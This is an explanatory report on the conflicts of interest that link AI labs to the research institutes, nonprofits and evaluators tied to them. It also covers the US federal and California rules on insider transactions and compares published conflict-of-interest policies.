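# Conflicts of interest in research organisations tied to AI labs, and how boards decide on insider transactions

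## What counts as a conflict of interest, and which AI research bodies are tied to a lab?

A person or organisation has a conflict of interest when another interest could sway a decision they make on someone else's behalf. The conflict exists whether or not that interest changes the decision. A charity director who owns a building the charity wants to rent has a conflict even if she would charge a fair rent, because the charity needs her judgement on the price and she would gain from a high rent.

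Many of the bodies that study, fund or oversee artificial intelligence (AI) have an interest of this kind in a company that builds it, known in the field as a lab. Some research institutes are part of a lab, some nonprofits share directors with one, and others take a lab's money or need its models for their work. Most of these bodies operate from the United States, so mainly American rules apply to them.

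### The basic terms

A conflict of interest is actual when a person faces a decision that their interest could affect, and potential when they have the interest but no such decision has come up. It is perceived when outsiders could reasonably suspect an interest, even if there is none. For example, a researcher at a testing body who owns shares in a lab has a potential conflict while the body tests only other companies' models. The conflict becomes actual when the lab submits a model and she helps to score it. If she sold the shares last year but outsiders don't know, the conflict is only perceived, though the test can still lose credibility.

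When a researcher has an individual conflict of interest, the usual remedy is recusal, which means she stays out of the discussion and the vote. An institutional conflict belongs to the organisation itself. If a lab pays half of a testing body's budget, everyone's salary there depends partly on the lab, and no individual's recusal changes that. The body can refuse the money, find other funders, hand the decision to an outsider, or disclose the conflict and accept it.

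Directors owe their organisation a duty of loyalty, which means that when they act for it, they must put its interests ahead of their own and anyone else's. A person who sits on two boards owes this duty to both, which becomes awkward when the two organisations do business with each other. An insider transaction is a deal between an organisation and one of its directors, officers or major backers, or a business in which one of them has a stake. Accountants and regulators call this a "related-party" or "related-person" transaction.

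Boards often point to their independent directors when an insider transaction comes up. An independent director has no material tie to the company in general, while a disinterested director has no material stake in the particular deal and no material tie to someone who has one. For example, a retired judge with no links to a lab may be independent and yet own part of the start-up that the lab wants to buy. She is an interested director for that vote despite her general independence.

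### The ties that create conflicts

The most visible tie is a leader who serves both the research body and the lab. The nonprofit Partnership on AI brings companies, academics and campaigners together on AI policy, and its *Our Team* page lists board members from Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Shared staff and offices create similar ties below the leadership. Someone who works half the week in a lab's building hears the lab's side of arguments and may hope for a job there.

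Financial support can come as donations, contracts, loans or free services. People who hold equity in a lab, meaning shares or options, gain when the lab's value rises. A conflict can also come through family, such as a spouse's salary from a lab or a brother's shares in one. A research body may also depend on a lab for models or computing. The most advanced models usually run only on computers that the lab controls, so an outside tester needs the lab's permission and often its free credits.

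### The types of body

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls a lab. It appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes ChatGPT. jeanne-s (2026), working from public information, puts the Foundation's stake at 26% in March 2026. The stake was worth roughly $130 billion in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Sam Altman runs the company and is also a director of the Foundation, according to Inside Philanthropy. The Foundation's *Form 990* for 2024, the annual return that US charities file with the tax authorities, lists him as principal officer. Staff also move between the two. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, became the Foundation's head of AI resilience when it pledged in March 2026 to give away $1 billion within a year (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate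 some of the jobs*, 2026).

The Anthropic Institute is part of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic introduced it on 11 March 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, heads the institute, which combines three Anthropic teams that stress-test models, study how people use them, and track their economic effects. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* puts the staff at around 30. Anthropic promises candid reports based on information that only people inside a lab can see. It also expects the findings to guide the company's conduct, and it hired the economist Zoë Hitzig to connect the economic research to model training. The institute can inform the public, but it is not an independent check on Anthropic, and recusal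 cannot fix this because every researcher works for the company under study.

OpenResearch is a nonprofit whose board includes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It began in 2015 as YC Research, an offshoot of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which Altman then ran. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) described it as separate from OpenAI but reported that it had received more than $20 million from Altman and OpenAI's nonprofit. Its best-known project gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. Altman gave $14 million for the study and raised another $46 million, according to The Hustle's *What happened in Sam Altman's basic income study*.

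OpenResearch's *About us* page lists three board members: Altman, the chief operating officer Chris Clark and the research director Elizabeth Rhodes. ProPublica's charity database page, *Open Research Lab Inc*, lists Altman as an unpaid director in every tax return from 2016 to 2024. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2022 names Clark as secretary and treasurer of its nonprofit. He was also OpenResearch's chief operating officer and a director that year.

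The tax returns also show a large insider transaction. OpenResearch's liabilities grew from $5.3 million in 2016 to $15.0 million in 2023, and ProPublica marks the return for each of those years as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions. OpenResearch later amended its 2023 return, and *Open Research Lab Inc*, a page on the charity-data site Siviq, shows that $14.86 million of the debt was in loans from officers, directors, trustees or key employees. The balance sheet groups these people on one line and does not identify the lender. Interest for the year was $146,812, a rate of about 1%. The loans grew by exactly that amount, so OpenResearch seems to have added the interest to the debt instead of paying it.

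That is cheap credit for a charity whose liabilities were more than four times its assets, and it shows that an insider deal can favour the organisation. Such a loan still gives the lender leverage, because a charity that cannot repay depends on the lender not to demand its money. OpenResearch received $18.2 million in contributions in 2024, and by the end of that year its liabilities had fallen to $32,235. The totals don't show whether it repaid the loans out of new gifts or the lender forgave them. In its amended 2023 return, OpenResearch counted all three of its voting directors as independent, although one was its chief operating officer and insiders had lent it nearly $15 million.

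The ARC Prize Foundation's work is more closely linked to its leaders' business. It runs ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests meant to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human. François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded the foundation in 2024. In January 2025 they also started a lab, Ndea (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which describes itself on Y Combinator's website as entirely focused on developing AGI. Chollet and Knoop hold two of the three board seats listed on the foundation's team page, and its president, Greg Kamradt, holds the third. Knoop also had investments in other AI companies, including Cognition and Braintrust, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns*.

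The testing policy in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* requires board members and staff to disclose equity, advisory roles and past or pending jobs at any lab whose models the foundation tests. They must also recuse themselves from decisions about testing that lab or publishing its results. If Ndea submitted a system, Kamradt would be the only board member allowed to take part in those decisions.

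Labs also fund the ARC Prize Foundation. In November 2025 the foundation welcomed five of them as sponsors in *Announcing ARC Prize Verified*. By August 2026 reported contributions included $2 million from Ndea and $1 million from Elon Musk's lab xAI, according to AI Engineer, a site for the industry's engineers. The foundation's testing policy rules out special influence for sponsors over benchmark design. Yet on its donation page, *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, the foundation offers select donors a place in advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for future benchmarks, and says it may invite significant contributors onto the board. These positions are hard to reconcile unless labs are ineligible for such roles, and neither page excludes them.

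The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from labs whose products it tests. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, launched it on 5 May 2026. The institute started with a $20 million annual budget, according to a CNN story carried by the broadcaster KRDO. Its funders include Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, all of which Common Sense Media lists as "industry-related". That label is fair for the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a quarter of the company behind ChatGPT. Common Sense Media acknowledges that some funders make products the institute tests, and it claims complete editorial independence over the results.

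Common Sense Media (2026) also says in its launch announcement that current employees and affiliates of funders may not join the institute's board of advisors. This rule addresses individual conflicts among the advisors, but the institutional conflict remains. Its size is unclear because neither the announcement nor the institute's website discloses how much the labs pay. Common Sense Media also has a political tie to OpenAI, since the two merged their competing California ballot proposals on children's safety into a single measure in January 2026 (Common Sense Media, 2026).

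Outside evaluators that take no money from a lab may still need its cooperation. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI systems, takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, the labs with the most capable models. It does use "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the units of text by which labs meter the use of their models. METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it cannot mitigate. Apollo Research is in a similar position, since it has evaluated OpenAI's models in collaboration with an OpenAI safety committee, as jeanne-s notes.

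The table lists the ties by type, with the date for which each is on record. It has no column for family ties because none of the documents cited above establishes one. A dash means only that these documents do not establish a tie of that type.

| Body and type | Shared leaders or staff | Funding | Equity | Models, information or computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation: controls a lab | Altman (2024 tax return); Zaremba (March 2026) | — | 26% of OpenAI (March 2026) | — |
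| Anthropic Institute: inside a lab | Entire staff (March 2026) | Part of the company (March 2026) | — | Internal information (March 2026) |
| OpenResearch: lab leader on the board | Altman (2016–2024); Clark (2022) | Over $20 million from Altman and OpenAI's nonprofit (by July 2024) | — | — |
| ARC Prize Foundation: founders run a lab | Chollet and Knoop (since January 2025) | $2 million from Ndea, $1 million from xAI (August 2026) | Knoop's AI investments (at Ndea's launch) | May accept labs' credits (current policy) |
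| Youth AI Safety Institute: labs fund it | — | Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (May 2026) | — | — |
| METR: outside evaluator | — | Refuses AI companies' money (current website) | — | Free tokens and access from five companies (current website) |
| Apollo Research: outside evaluator | — | — | — | Evaluations of OpenAI's models (by March 2026) |

### Why the ties arise, and what they can distort

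Research bodies form ties with labs partly because they need expertise. Labs employ many of the people who understand advanced models, so a body that wants such people often hires them from a lab or shares them with one. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests and now wants to build a system with the abilities they measure, and he presumably uses the same knowledge for both. Testers also need access, because only the lab can open an unreleased model to them. Testing is expensive too. The ARC Prize Foundation caps each test run at $10,000 and gives expense as one reason it cannot test every model. Money can come from elsewhere, though. METR relies on foundations, individual donors and some public funding, which suggests that an evaluator can do without a lab's money more easily than without its models.

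Most obviously, a tie can distort prices. A charity that rents, buys or borrows from an insider may pay too much, and the insider may be the person best placed to stop anyone from questioning the price.

The choice of research questions is harder to examine, since nobody can inspect studies that a body never proposed. In 2023 OpenResearch worked on unconditional cash payments and the economic effects of AI. Both subjects bear on how society should respond to the products that Altman's company sells, so a director with his interests has reasons to prefer some questions to others. This does not make the research wrong, and academics from several universities led the cash study.

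A conflict of interest can lead a research body to delay, soften or withhold its findings. Some of the tied bodies have nonetheless published results that their backers probably did not want. OpenResearch's cash study found essentially no improvement in physical health, and Common Sense Media has rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. These cases suggest that funding does not always lead to favourable findings. They are weaker evidence about the Youth AI Safety Institute, because Common Sense Media had already published critical assessments of both chatbots before the institute opened. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to limit delays by requiring itself to publish results for a previously unreleased model within 30 days of the model's public release, and sponsors cannot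 impose a longer embargo.

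## What does the law require when a nonprofit deals with its own insiders?

US law on insider transactions deals mainly with price. A charity may usually rent from, buy from or hire its own directors as long as it does not overpay them, though some states also regulate how the board approves the deal. Federal tax law penalises insiders who receive more from a charity than they provide in return, while state law sets directors' duties and determines who can sue them.

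The federal rules are strictest for private foundations, which typically get their money from one person, family or company. Most other charities are public charities, which typically get support from many donors or the public. The state where a charity incorporated generally sets the rules for its directors' conduct, even if all its staff work elsewhere.

### Overpaying an insider: section 4958

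Section 4958 of the US Internal Revenue Code taxes excess benefit transactions at public charities and some other tax-exempt organisations. In these transactions, the organisation gives an insider, directly or through someone else, more than it receives in return. Congress added the section in 1996, according to the U.S. Code's *Taxes on excess benefit transactions*. Until then, the main sanction was to revoke the charity's tax exemption, which could hurt the charity more than the insider. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can still propose revocation in appropriate cases, according to its *Excise tax on excess benefit transactions*.

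The statute calls an insider a "disqualified person", meaning anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the organisation at any time in the five years before the deal. A director who resigns a month before selling the charity a building is therefore still covered. Voting directors, chief executives and finance chiefs count automatically, and others may count because of their actual influence. Adler & Colvin's *Excess Benefit Transactions* (2017), a law firm's guide, lists founders, substantial contributors and people who control a significant part of the budget. A lab that pays for much of a testing body's work could therefore be a disqualified person without holding a board seat.

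Some of an insider's relatives are also disqualified persons. The Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the detailed rules under the statute, lists spouses, siblings, ancestors, children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren, along with the spouses of siblings and of those descendants. Cousins and unmarried partners are not listed.

A company is a disqualified person if insiders and their relatives together own more than 35% of its voting power. For a partnership the test is more than 35% of the profits, and for a trust more than 35% of the beneficial interest. The Code of Federal Regulations excludes votes that someone holds only as a director or trustee. If two directors of a charity each own 20% of a company's voting shares, neither stake is enough alone, but the combined 40% makes the company a disqualified person. The same test applies to Ndea, the lab of the ARC Prize Foundation's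 founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop. If they together own more than 35% of Ndea's voting power, and the foundation is a public charity, overpaying Ndea would trigger the tax.

The excess benefit is the value the insider receives minus the value the charity gets in return. A charity can count a benefit as pay for an insider's work only if it clearly indicated that intention. For example, if a director lives rent-free in a charity's flat and nobody recorded the flat as part of her salary, she usually cannot claim years later that it was.

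### What a $1 million overpayment costs

If a public charity pays one of its directors $3 million for a building worth $2 million, the excess benefit is $1 million. The director owes the government 25% of that, or $250,000. She must also "correct" the transaction by repaying the charity the $1 million with interest, and she can't use a promissory note to do it.

If she doesn't correct the transaction in time, she owes a further tax of 200%, or $2 million. The deadline is when the IRS sends a formal notice of the tax due or assesses the tax, whichever comes first. The IRS may cancel the second tax if she then repays within a 90-day correction period, according to the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions*. If she repays only part of what she owes, the 200% applies to the rest. The table leaves out interest.

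| Repaid to the charity in time | First tax (25%) | Second tax (200% of the unpaid part) | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $250,000 | None | $250,000 |
| $600,000 | $250,000 | $800,000 | $1.05 million |
| Nothing | $250,000 | $2 million | $2.25 million |

The taxes go to the government, and the charity recovers only what the director repays.

The directors and officers who approved the purchase face a much smaller tax. A manager who knowingly takes part owes 10% of the excess benefit, which would be $100,000 here, but the law caps this tax at $20,000 per transaction for all the managers together. If five directors knowingly approved the purchase and split the tax equally, each would pay $4,000. Congress last raised the cap in 2006, from $10,000.

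Even this tax is easy to avoid. A manager owes it only if they actually knew the facts that made the deal excessive, and having reason to know them is not enough. Managers also don't owe it if they gave a suitable professional all the facts and relied on a reasoned written opinion, or if they opposed the deal in a responsible way. So although the penalties give the insider a strong reason to return the money, a careless board has little reason to stop the deal.

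### How a board can establish that a price is reasonable

If a charity follows three steps set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the law presumes that an insider's pay is reasonable, or that the price of property or of its use is fair. The IRS then needs evidence to overturn this presumption.

The first step is approval in advance by people without a conflict. The approval can come from the board, one of its committees or, where state law permits, others whom the board authorises. No one who approves the deal may benefit from it as an insider, belong to the family of an insider who does, or have a material financial interest that it affects. They also may not work under such an insider or receive pay that the insider approves. A director cannot approve an insider's deal if that insider approves one for her in return. A conflicted director may come to the meeting to answer questions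 but must leave before the debate and the vote.

These conditions can leave a small board with nobody eligible to vote. If the ARC Prize Foundation bought something from Ndea, only Greg Kamradt could approve it. But if Chollet and Knoop direct his work or approve his pay, he would also have a conflict under the regulation. The foundation would then need to add directors or authorise outsiders to approve the price.

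Next, the approving body needs comparability data, meaning evidence of what unrelated parties pay for the same thing. For property, this could be an independent appraisal or competitive bids. For pay, it could be a salary survey or a written job offer from a similar institution.

The pay data must come from organisations comparable to the one setting the salary. In one of the regulation's examples, a university committee sets its president's pay at 600 units, relying on a national survey in which presidents earn between 100 and 700. The data are inadequate because the survey does not sort universities by size, revenue or region, and the committee has no other information. In another version of the example, the survey shows that comparable universities in the same area pay 200 to 300, and a salary of 275 passes. Charities with annual receipts below $1 million face a lighter standard and need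 pay data from only three comparable organisations. A small theatre, for example, can collect these data by telephone.

Finally, the body must document its decision by its next meeting or within 60 days of the final action, whichever is later. The records must include the terms and date of the approval, who attended the debate and who voted, the data the body used and its source, and what any conflicted member did. If the body approves a price outside the range in its data, it must record why.

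Once a charity has done all this, the IRS can challenge the price only with enough contrary evidence to outweigh the comparability data. If the contract sets a fixed payment, the IRS can generally use only facts that existed when the parties signed it, so it cannot object to a price merely because the deal later turned out badly. The steps are optional, and skipping them does not imply that the charity overpaid.

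The procedure works best for goods and services with an active market, such as office space and accounting. A charity that buys early access to an unreleased model may find no comparable sale, which makes the presumption hard to establish.

### The stricter ban for private foundations

Section 4941 of the tax code bans most transactions between a private foundation and its insiders, even when the price is fair. A director cannot sell a building to the foundation even at half its market value, although she may donate it. The foundation may use office space she owns only if she charges nothing. But it may pay insiders reasonable amounts for personal services it needs for its charitable work.

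Section 4941 also taxes a larger amount. A director who sells a $2 million building for $2 million owes nothing under section 4958, but under section 4941 she owes 10% of the whole amount, or $200,000, for each year or part of a year until she corrects the transaction, which normally means undoing the sale. The second tax is again 200%, but of the whole amount.

OpenResearch's loans from insiders show how the two regimes differ. At about 1% interest, the loans are unlikely to count as excess benefit transactions. A private foundation could not have taken the same loan from a director, because section 4941 allows insiders to lend to a foundation only if they charge no interest. The ban means the IRS doesn't have to argue over what a fair price would have been, but it also rules out some deals that would help the charity.

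Section 4958 applies to the OpenAI Foundation because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity, although some commentators speculated that it had become a private foundation when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A New York Times report of 1 December 2026, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), also describes it as not private.

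As a public charity, the Foundation may do business with its directors at a fair price. It is also exempt from the rule that private foundations must pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. According to the same report, a new tax filing values the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to $26.8 billion in shares. If the payout rule applied to the whole stake, the Foundation would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025.

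### California's rules and how far they reach

California has its own law on self-dealing by charities, which it calls nonprofit public benefit corporations. (These are different from the for-profit public benefit corporations that run OpenAI and Anthropic.) California's *Corporations Code Section 5233* covers transactions in which a director has a "material financial interest", and it sets no minimum shareholding. A director who owns 3% of a lab could therefore have a material interest in a deal between the lab and her charity, although 3% is far below the federal 35% threshold.

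A board can clear such a deal if it meets four conditions:

- The charity enters into the deal for its own benefit.
- The terms are fair and reasonable to the charity at the time.
- A majority of the directors in office approve the deal in advance and in good faith, knowing the material facts and the director's interest, and without counting her vote.
- The board reasonably investigates and concludes in good faith that the charity could not get a better arrangement with reasonable effort, or this is in fact true.

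The last condition is stricter than section 4958. A director might offer to rent the nonprofit an office at fair market value while an equally good one next door costs 20% less. The federal tax would not apply, but a California board that knew of the cheaper office would struggle to justify renting from the director.

A committee can approve a deal only if waiting for the full board is not reasonably practicable, and the board must then ratify it at its next meeting. The state's Attorney General or a court can also approve a deal. If nobody validly approves it, a court can order the interested director to pay damages or otherwise make the charity whole, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law*. Section 5233 does not apply when a board sets the pay of a director or officer.

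A director may sit on the boards of both organisations in a deal without having a financial interest in it. *California § 5234*, part of the state's Corporations Code, covers this case. The shared directorship does not by itself invalidate the contract if the charity's board knows about it and approves the deal in good faith without needing that director's vote. The contract can also stand if its terms are just and reasonable to the charity.

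Under Section 5227, no more than 49% of directors may be "interested persons", meaning people the charity has paid for services in the past 12 months, and their close relatives. On a board of nine, the limit is four. Reasonable pay for serving as a director does not count.

As worded, the limit applies to pay from the charity itself, so a director paid by a lab may not count towards it. All nine directors of OpenAI's nonprofit at the end of 2024 received pay from related organisations but not from the nonprofit, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year. Most were outside directors earning about $140,000 or less, but a board made up entirely of a lab's salaried executives could also stay within the limit.

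Sections 5227 and 5233 do not directly bind the OpenAI Foundation, because they cover nonprofits formed under California's own statute. The foundation's tax return lists a San Francisco address but gives Delaware as its legal home. Courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, including its directors' duties. A research body can therefore avoid California's rules on self-dealing and board membership by incorporating in Delaware, even if its whole staff works in California. This leaves its board more room to approve conflicted deals.

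California's charity supervision law also covers charities incorporated in other states if they do business or hold charitable property in California. They must register and file financial reports, and the Attorney General can investigate them and sue to protect their charitable assets. This is why OpenAI had to deal with California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, as well as Delaware's. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta during his review of its restructuring that its founders had considered a public charity the most effective vehicle for its mission. The federal tax rules apply wherever a US charity incorporates.

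### Who can take an insider to court

Only the IRS can impose the federal taxes on excess benefits. A donor or rival who suspects an excess benefit can report it but cannot sue to collect the tax.

In California, the Attorney General can sue over self-dealing under section 5233. The charity, a director, an officer, or anyone the Attorney General authorizes can also sue, as long as they bring the Attorney General into the case. This gives a dissenting director real power, which the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Turner v. Victoria* (Chief Justice Guerrero, 2023). The court let Debra Turner continue her lawsuit against her fellow directors after she lost her seat on the board. Otherwise, a board could have ended such a lawsuit by refusing to re-elect the director who brought it.

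California's time limits on lawsuits give charities a reason to report self-dealing transactions. If a charity files a written notice of the transaction with the state Attorney General, anyone who wants to sue over it has two years from the filing. Without a notice, most plaintiffs have three years and the Attorney General has ten. The Attorney General's responses to notices and requests for approval go into the charity's public file, so outsiders can sometimes learn of a deal from that file.

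State attorneys general have the broadest powers because they represent the public's interest in charitable assets. They can demand documents, ask a court to recover money or remove directors, and oppose a restructuring that would divert a charity's assets from its purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used this leverage to obtain commitments from OpenAI in 2025.

Members of the public usually have no standing to sue and can only ask an attorney general to act. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from critics of OpenAI's restructuring, called on both attorneys general to protect the nonprofit's charitable purpose. But Aprill and Loui warned in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that depleted budgets would make it hard for state and federal regulators to intervene effectively.

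### What the law leaves open

A deal with a lab can fall outside the federal control test, which has a 35% threshold, even when an insider has a large financial interest in the lab. A director who owns 3% of a lab worth $100 billion has a $3 billion stake, but her shares alone do not make the lab a disqualified person. A $1 million consultancy in which she held 40% of the votes would be a disqualified person. Section 4941 uses the same threshold for companies, so reclassifying a charity as a private foundation would not close this gap.

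The threshold makes some sense for overpayments, because if the charity overpaid the lab by $1 million, the director's 3% share of the gain would be only $30,000. Other rules may also apply to the deal. The lab could be a disqualified person because it founded or largely funds the charity, the IRS could argue that the director benefited indirectly, and California's materiality test could apply if the charity incorporated there.

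The threshold makes less sense when the charity's research can change the lab's value. If a favourable test result raised that value by 1%, the director would gain $30 million on paper without the charity paying the lab anything. Section 4958 works poorly here because it compares the value of what a charity provides with the value of what it gets back, and a flattering report is hard to price. It works even less well when a director has quietly discouraged a study. Gifts from labs to the charities that test them also mostly fall outside the section, because the money goes into the charity.

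Under state law, a director who suppresses a finding to protect her shares breaches her duty of loyalty, and an attorney general could sue. But the state would have to prove what the charity lost and why she did it, and her motive would be hard to prove because research decisions usually have plausible scientific reasons. The IRS could also revoke the tax exemption of a charity that served a lab's private interests more than incidentally, but that would punish the charity's researchers and beneficiaries along with the director.

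Federal tax law does not require a charity to have a written conflict-of-interest policy. The IRS asks on Form 990 whether a charity has one, in a section on policies the tax code does not require. OpenAI's nonprofit answered yes for 2024. Section 5233 regulates individual deals and does not require a policy either. Some states do require one. New York's nonprofit law, for example, requires the corporations it governs to adopt a policy.

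## What do conflict-of-interest policies in AI research say?

The IRS offers charities a sample conflict-of-interest policy in its instructions for Form 1023, the application for tax exemption, and tells them to use whatever policy fits them best. A separate IRS page, *Form 1023*, recommends such a policy as protection against charges of impropriety involving directors and officers. The sample deals mainly with transactions that could enrich these people, so it is more useful for decisions such as renting an office than for decisions such as publishing a test result. Some AI research bodies have published rules, often only in summary, that also cover friendships, lab funding or control over findings.

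### The IRS's sample policy, clause by clause

The sample policy covers directors, principal officers and members of committees that use the board's powers, but not other staff. A researcher who scores a lab's model for a testing body could therefore own shares in that lab without the policy applying to her.

The policy's procedures apply only when a person it covers has a financial interest. The interest can be direct or come through business, investment or family. It can be a stake in an organisation that the charity deals with, or pay from that organisation or from the charity. A possible future stake or job also counts if the charity is negotiating with the organisation. Pay includes gifts and favours unless they are insubstantial. There is no minimum stake, so a director who owned 3% of a lab would have to declare it before the charity bought anything from the lab.

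In other respects the sample is narrower than tax law. The Council on Foundations warns grantmakers in *Conflicts of Interest and Form 1023* that the sample's "interested persons" are a smaller group than the tax code's "disqualified persons", who include donors. The Council also notes that personal and political ties can divide a director's loyalties. The sample does not cover a director's close friendship with a lab's chief executive or a lab's donations to the charity.

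A person with a financial interest must disclose it when there is an actual or possible conflict, which usually means when a deal comes up. She must also have a chance to give the board all the material facts. She then leaves the room while the other members decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict. This stops her from deciding her own case, but the colleagues who decide it may want similar treatment later.

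She may then argue for the deal, but she must leave again before the discussion and the vote. The chair can appoint a disinterested person or committee to look for alternatives. Like a California board, the directors must check whether the charity could get better terms elsewhere. If it could not, a majority of the disinterested directors decides whether the deal is fair, reasonable and in the charity's best interest. For example, if a testing nonprofit wants to rent computing power from a company that its treasurer partly owns, the treasurer declares his shares, answers questions and leaves. The other directors get quotes from rival suppliers before they vote.

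The minutes must name everyone with a financial interest, describe the interest, and record whether the board found a conflict and what alternatives it discussed. They must also record attendance and votes, which a charity has to do to earn the federal presumption of a fair price. A separate article bars directors from voting on their own pay.

Each year, directors, principal officers and committee members sign a statement that they have received, read and understood the policy and agreed to comply with it. They do not have to list their shares or outside jobs in the statement. A board that wants a register of interests has to add one. Otherwise, it depends on members to notice a conflict and speak up.

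Under the sample policy, if the board has reasonable cause to think that a member hid a conflict, it must tell her why and let her explain. If it investigates and still concludes that she hid one, it must take "appropriate disciplinary and corrective action". The policy sets no penalties and doesn't specify whether the board should cancel the deal.

The main gap for a research body is that the procedure applies only to a "transaction or arrangement". That would include a contract to test a lab's model, but it might not include a decision to drop a critical study of that lab, because no deal is involved. To cover such decisions, a research body has to add them, and the staff who make them, to the policy.

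### What METR, Apollo and Coefficient Giving publish

The evaluator METR gives its position in two sentences on its *About* page, which links to a full policy. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists four rules, which it describes as some details of an internal policy. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety research, has a longer *Conflict of Interest Policy*, but this is also a public summary of an internal document.

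The table compares these summaries. A dash means that the summary does not address the point, and the full policy may still do so.

| Subject | METR | Apollo Research | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | — | Anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of its evaluation | Grant investigators declare financial interests; no staff member may trade restricted securities |
| Family and friends | — | — | Grant investigators declare family, romantic partners and close friends |
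| Past employers | — | — | Grant investigators declare them |
| Gifts to staff | — | — | Refuse if socially acceptable; otherwise disclose any worth over $50 |
| Board seats | — | — | Discouraged, especially at grantees, but sometimes allowed |
| Payment by labs | No money from AI companies or their staff; free tokens allowed | Market-rate fees; no pay that depends on results; no separate grants or investments | Staff need prior approval for any outside payment |
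| Publishing unresolved conflicts | In its assessment reports | — | — |

METR and Apollo disagree about whether labs should pay evaluators, but both try to limit a lab's financial leverage. Apollo's ban on separate grants makes sense because a lab can withdraw a grant at any time, while a contract can fix a fee before anyone knows the results. Apollo's recusal rule also covers ordinary researchers, whom the IRS sample policy leaves out. But the rule applies to anyone "considered to have a financial interest", and Apollo does not explain who decides this or whether a spouse's shares count.

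Selling the shares goes further than recusal. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI and says she sold all her OpenAI equity to minimise real or perceived conflicts with METR's work. She would have sold earlier, but OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally and did not let her donate the shares or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she instead made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of their value. A policy that requires staff to sell private shares therefore needs an interim rule, such as recusal, for people who cannot yet sell.

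Evaluators can still face other pressures after selling their shares. Barnes writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR competes with the labs for researchers, and the labs' pay keeps rising.

Coefficient Giving's policy covers the widest range of personal ties. Its grant investigators keep a list of their relationships and financial interests, including mentors and people they have mentored, and update it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list, consults leadership, and recommends a remedy. The investigator may only have to tell the people who approve the grant about the conflict, may need an independent reviewer to assess the grant, or may have to withdraw. The choice depends on how strong the conflict is, how likely bias is, and whether another suitable reviewer is available. Coefficient Giving promises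 never to hold excessive disclosure against anyone, but it may treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue.

Under this arrangement, specialists decide instead of the person's fellow directors, and a yearly list can reveal a conflict before a grant is discussed. But the lawyers work for the organisation's leaders, and the summary does not specify who decides when a leader has the conflict. The summary also covers only staff interests. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of the organisation's grants, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and a list of employees' friendships would not reveal that institutional conflict.

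As summarised, the investment restrictions ban trading in companies on a restricted list and trading on inside information, but they do not require anyone to sell shares they already own.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, lists potential conflicts of interest among the minimum information that evaluators should report. METR's promise to disclose conflicts covers only those it has not mitigated. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help people cause biological disasters, discloses in every public report whether it was funded for the assessment, along with other potential conflicts. SecureBio's approach is more useful to readers because they can judge for themselves whether a conflict was adequately mitigated.

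### Clauses for shared staff, offices and funding

An organisation that shares people, premises or money with a lab deals with it every day, so it needs a written agreement with the lab as well as a recusal rule. The agreement should first settle who pays for what. If a nonprofit uses 10 of the 100 desks in a lab's building and the building costs $2 million a year, its share by desks is $200,000. If the lab charges less, it is in effect donating the difference, which the nonprofit should disclose as lab funding. If the lab charges much more, the nonprofit may be overpaying an insider.

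The time and pay of shared employees should be divided in a similar way. Someone who spends three days a week at the nonprofit and two at the lab should get 60% of her salary from the nonprofit, and both employers should keep records of her time. The agreement should name her supervisor for each job, list the projects she must avoid, and limit the confidential information she can share between employers. None of the summaries from METR, Apollo, Coefficient Giving or SecureBio covers cost-sharing or the division of staff time. This omission is less surprising for evaluators that work at arm's length than it would be for an organisation housed in a lab's building.

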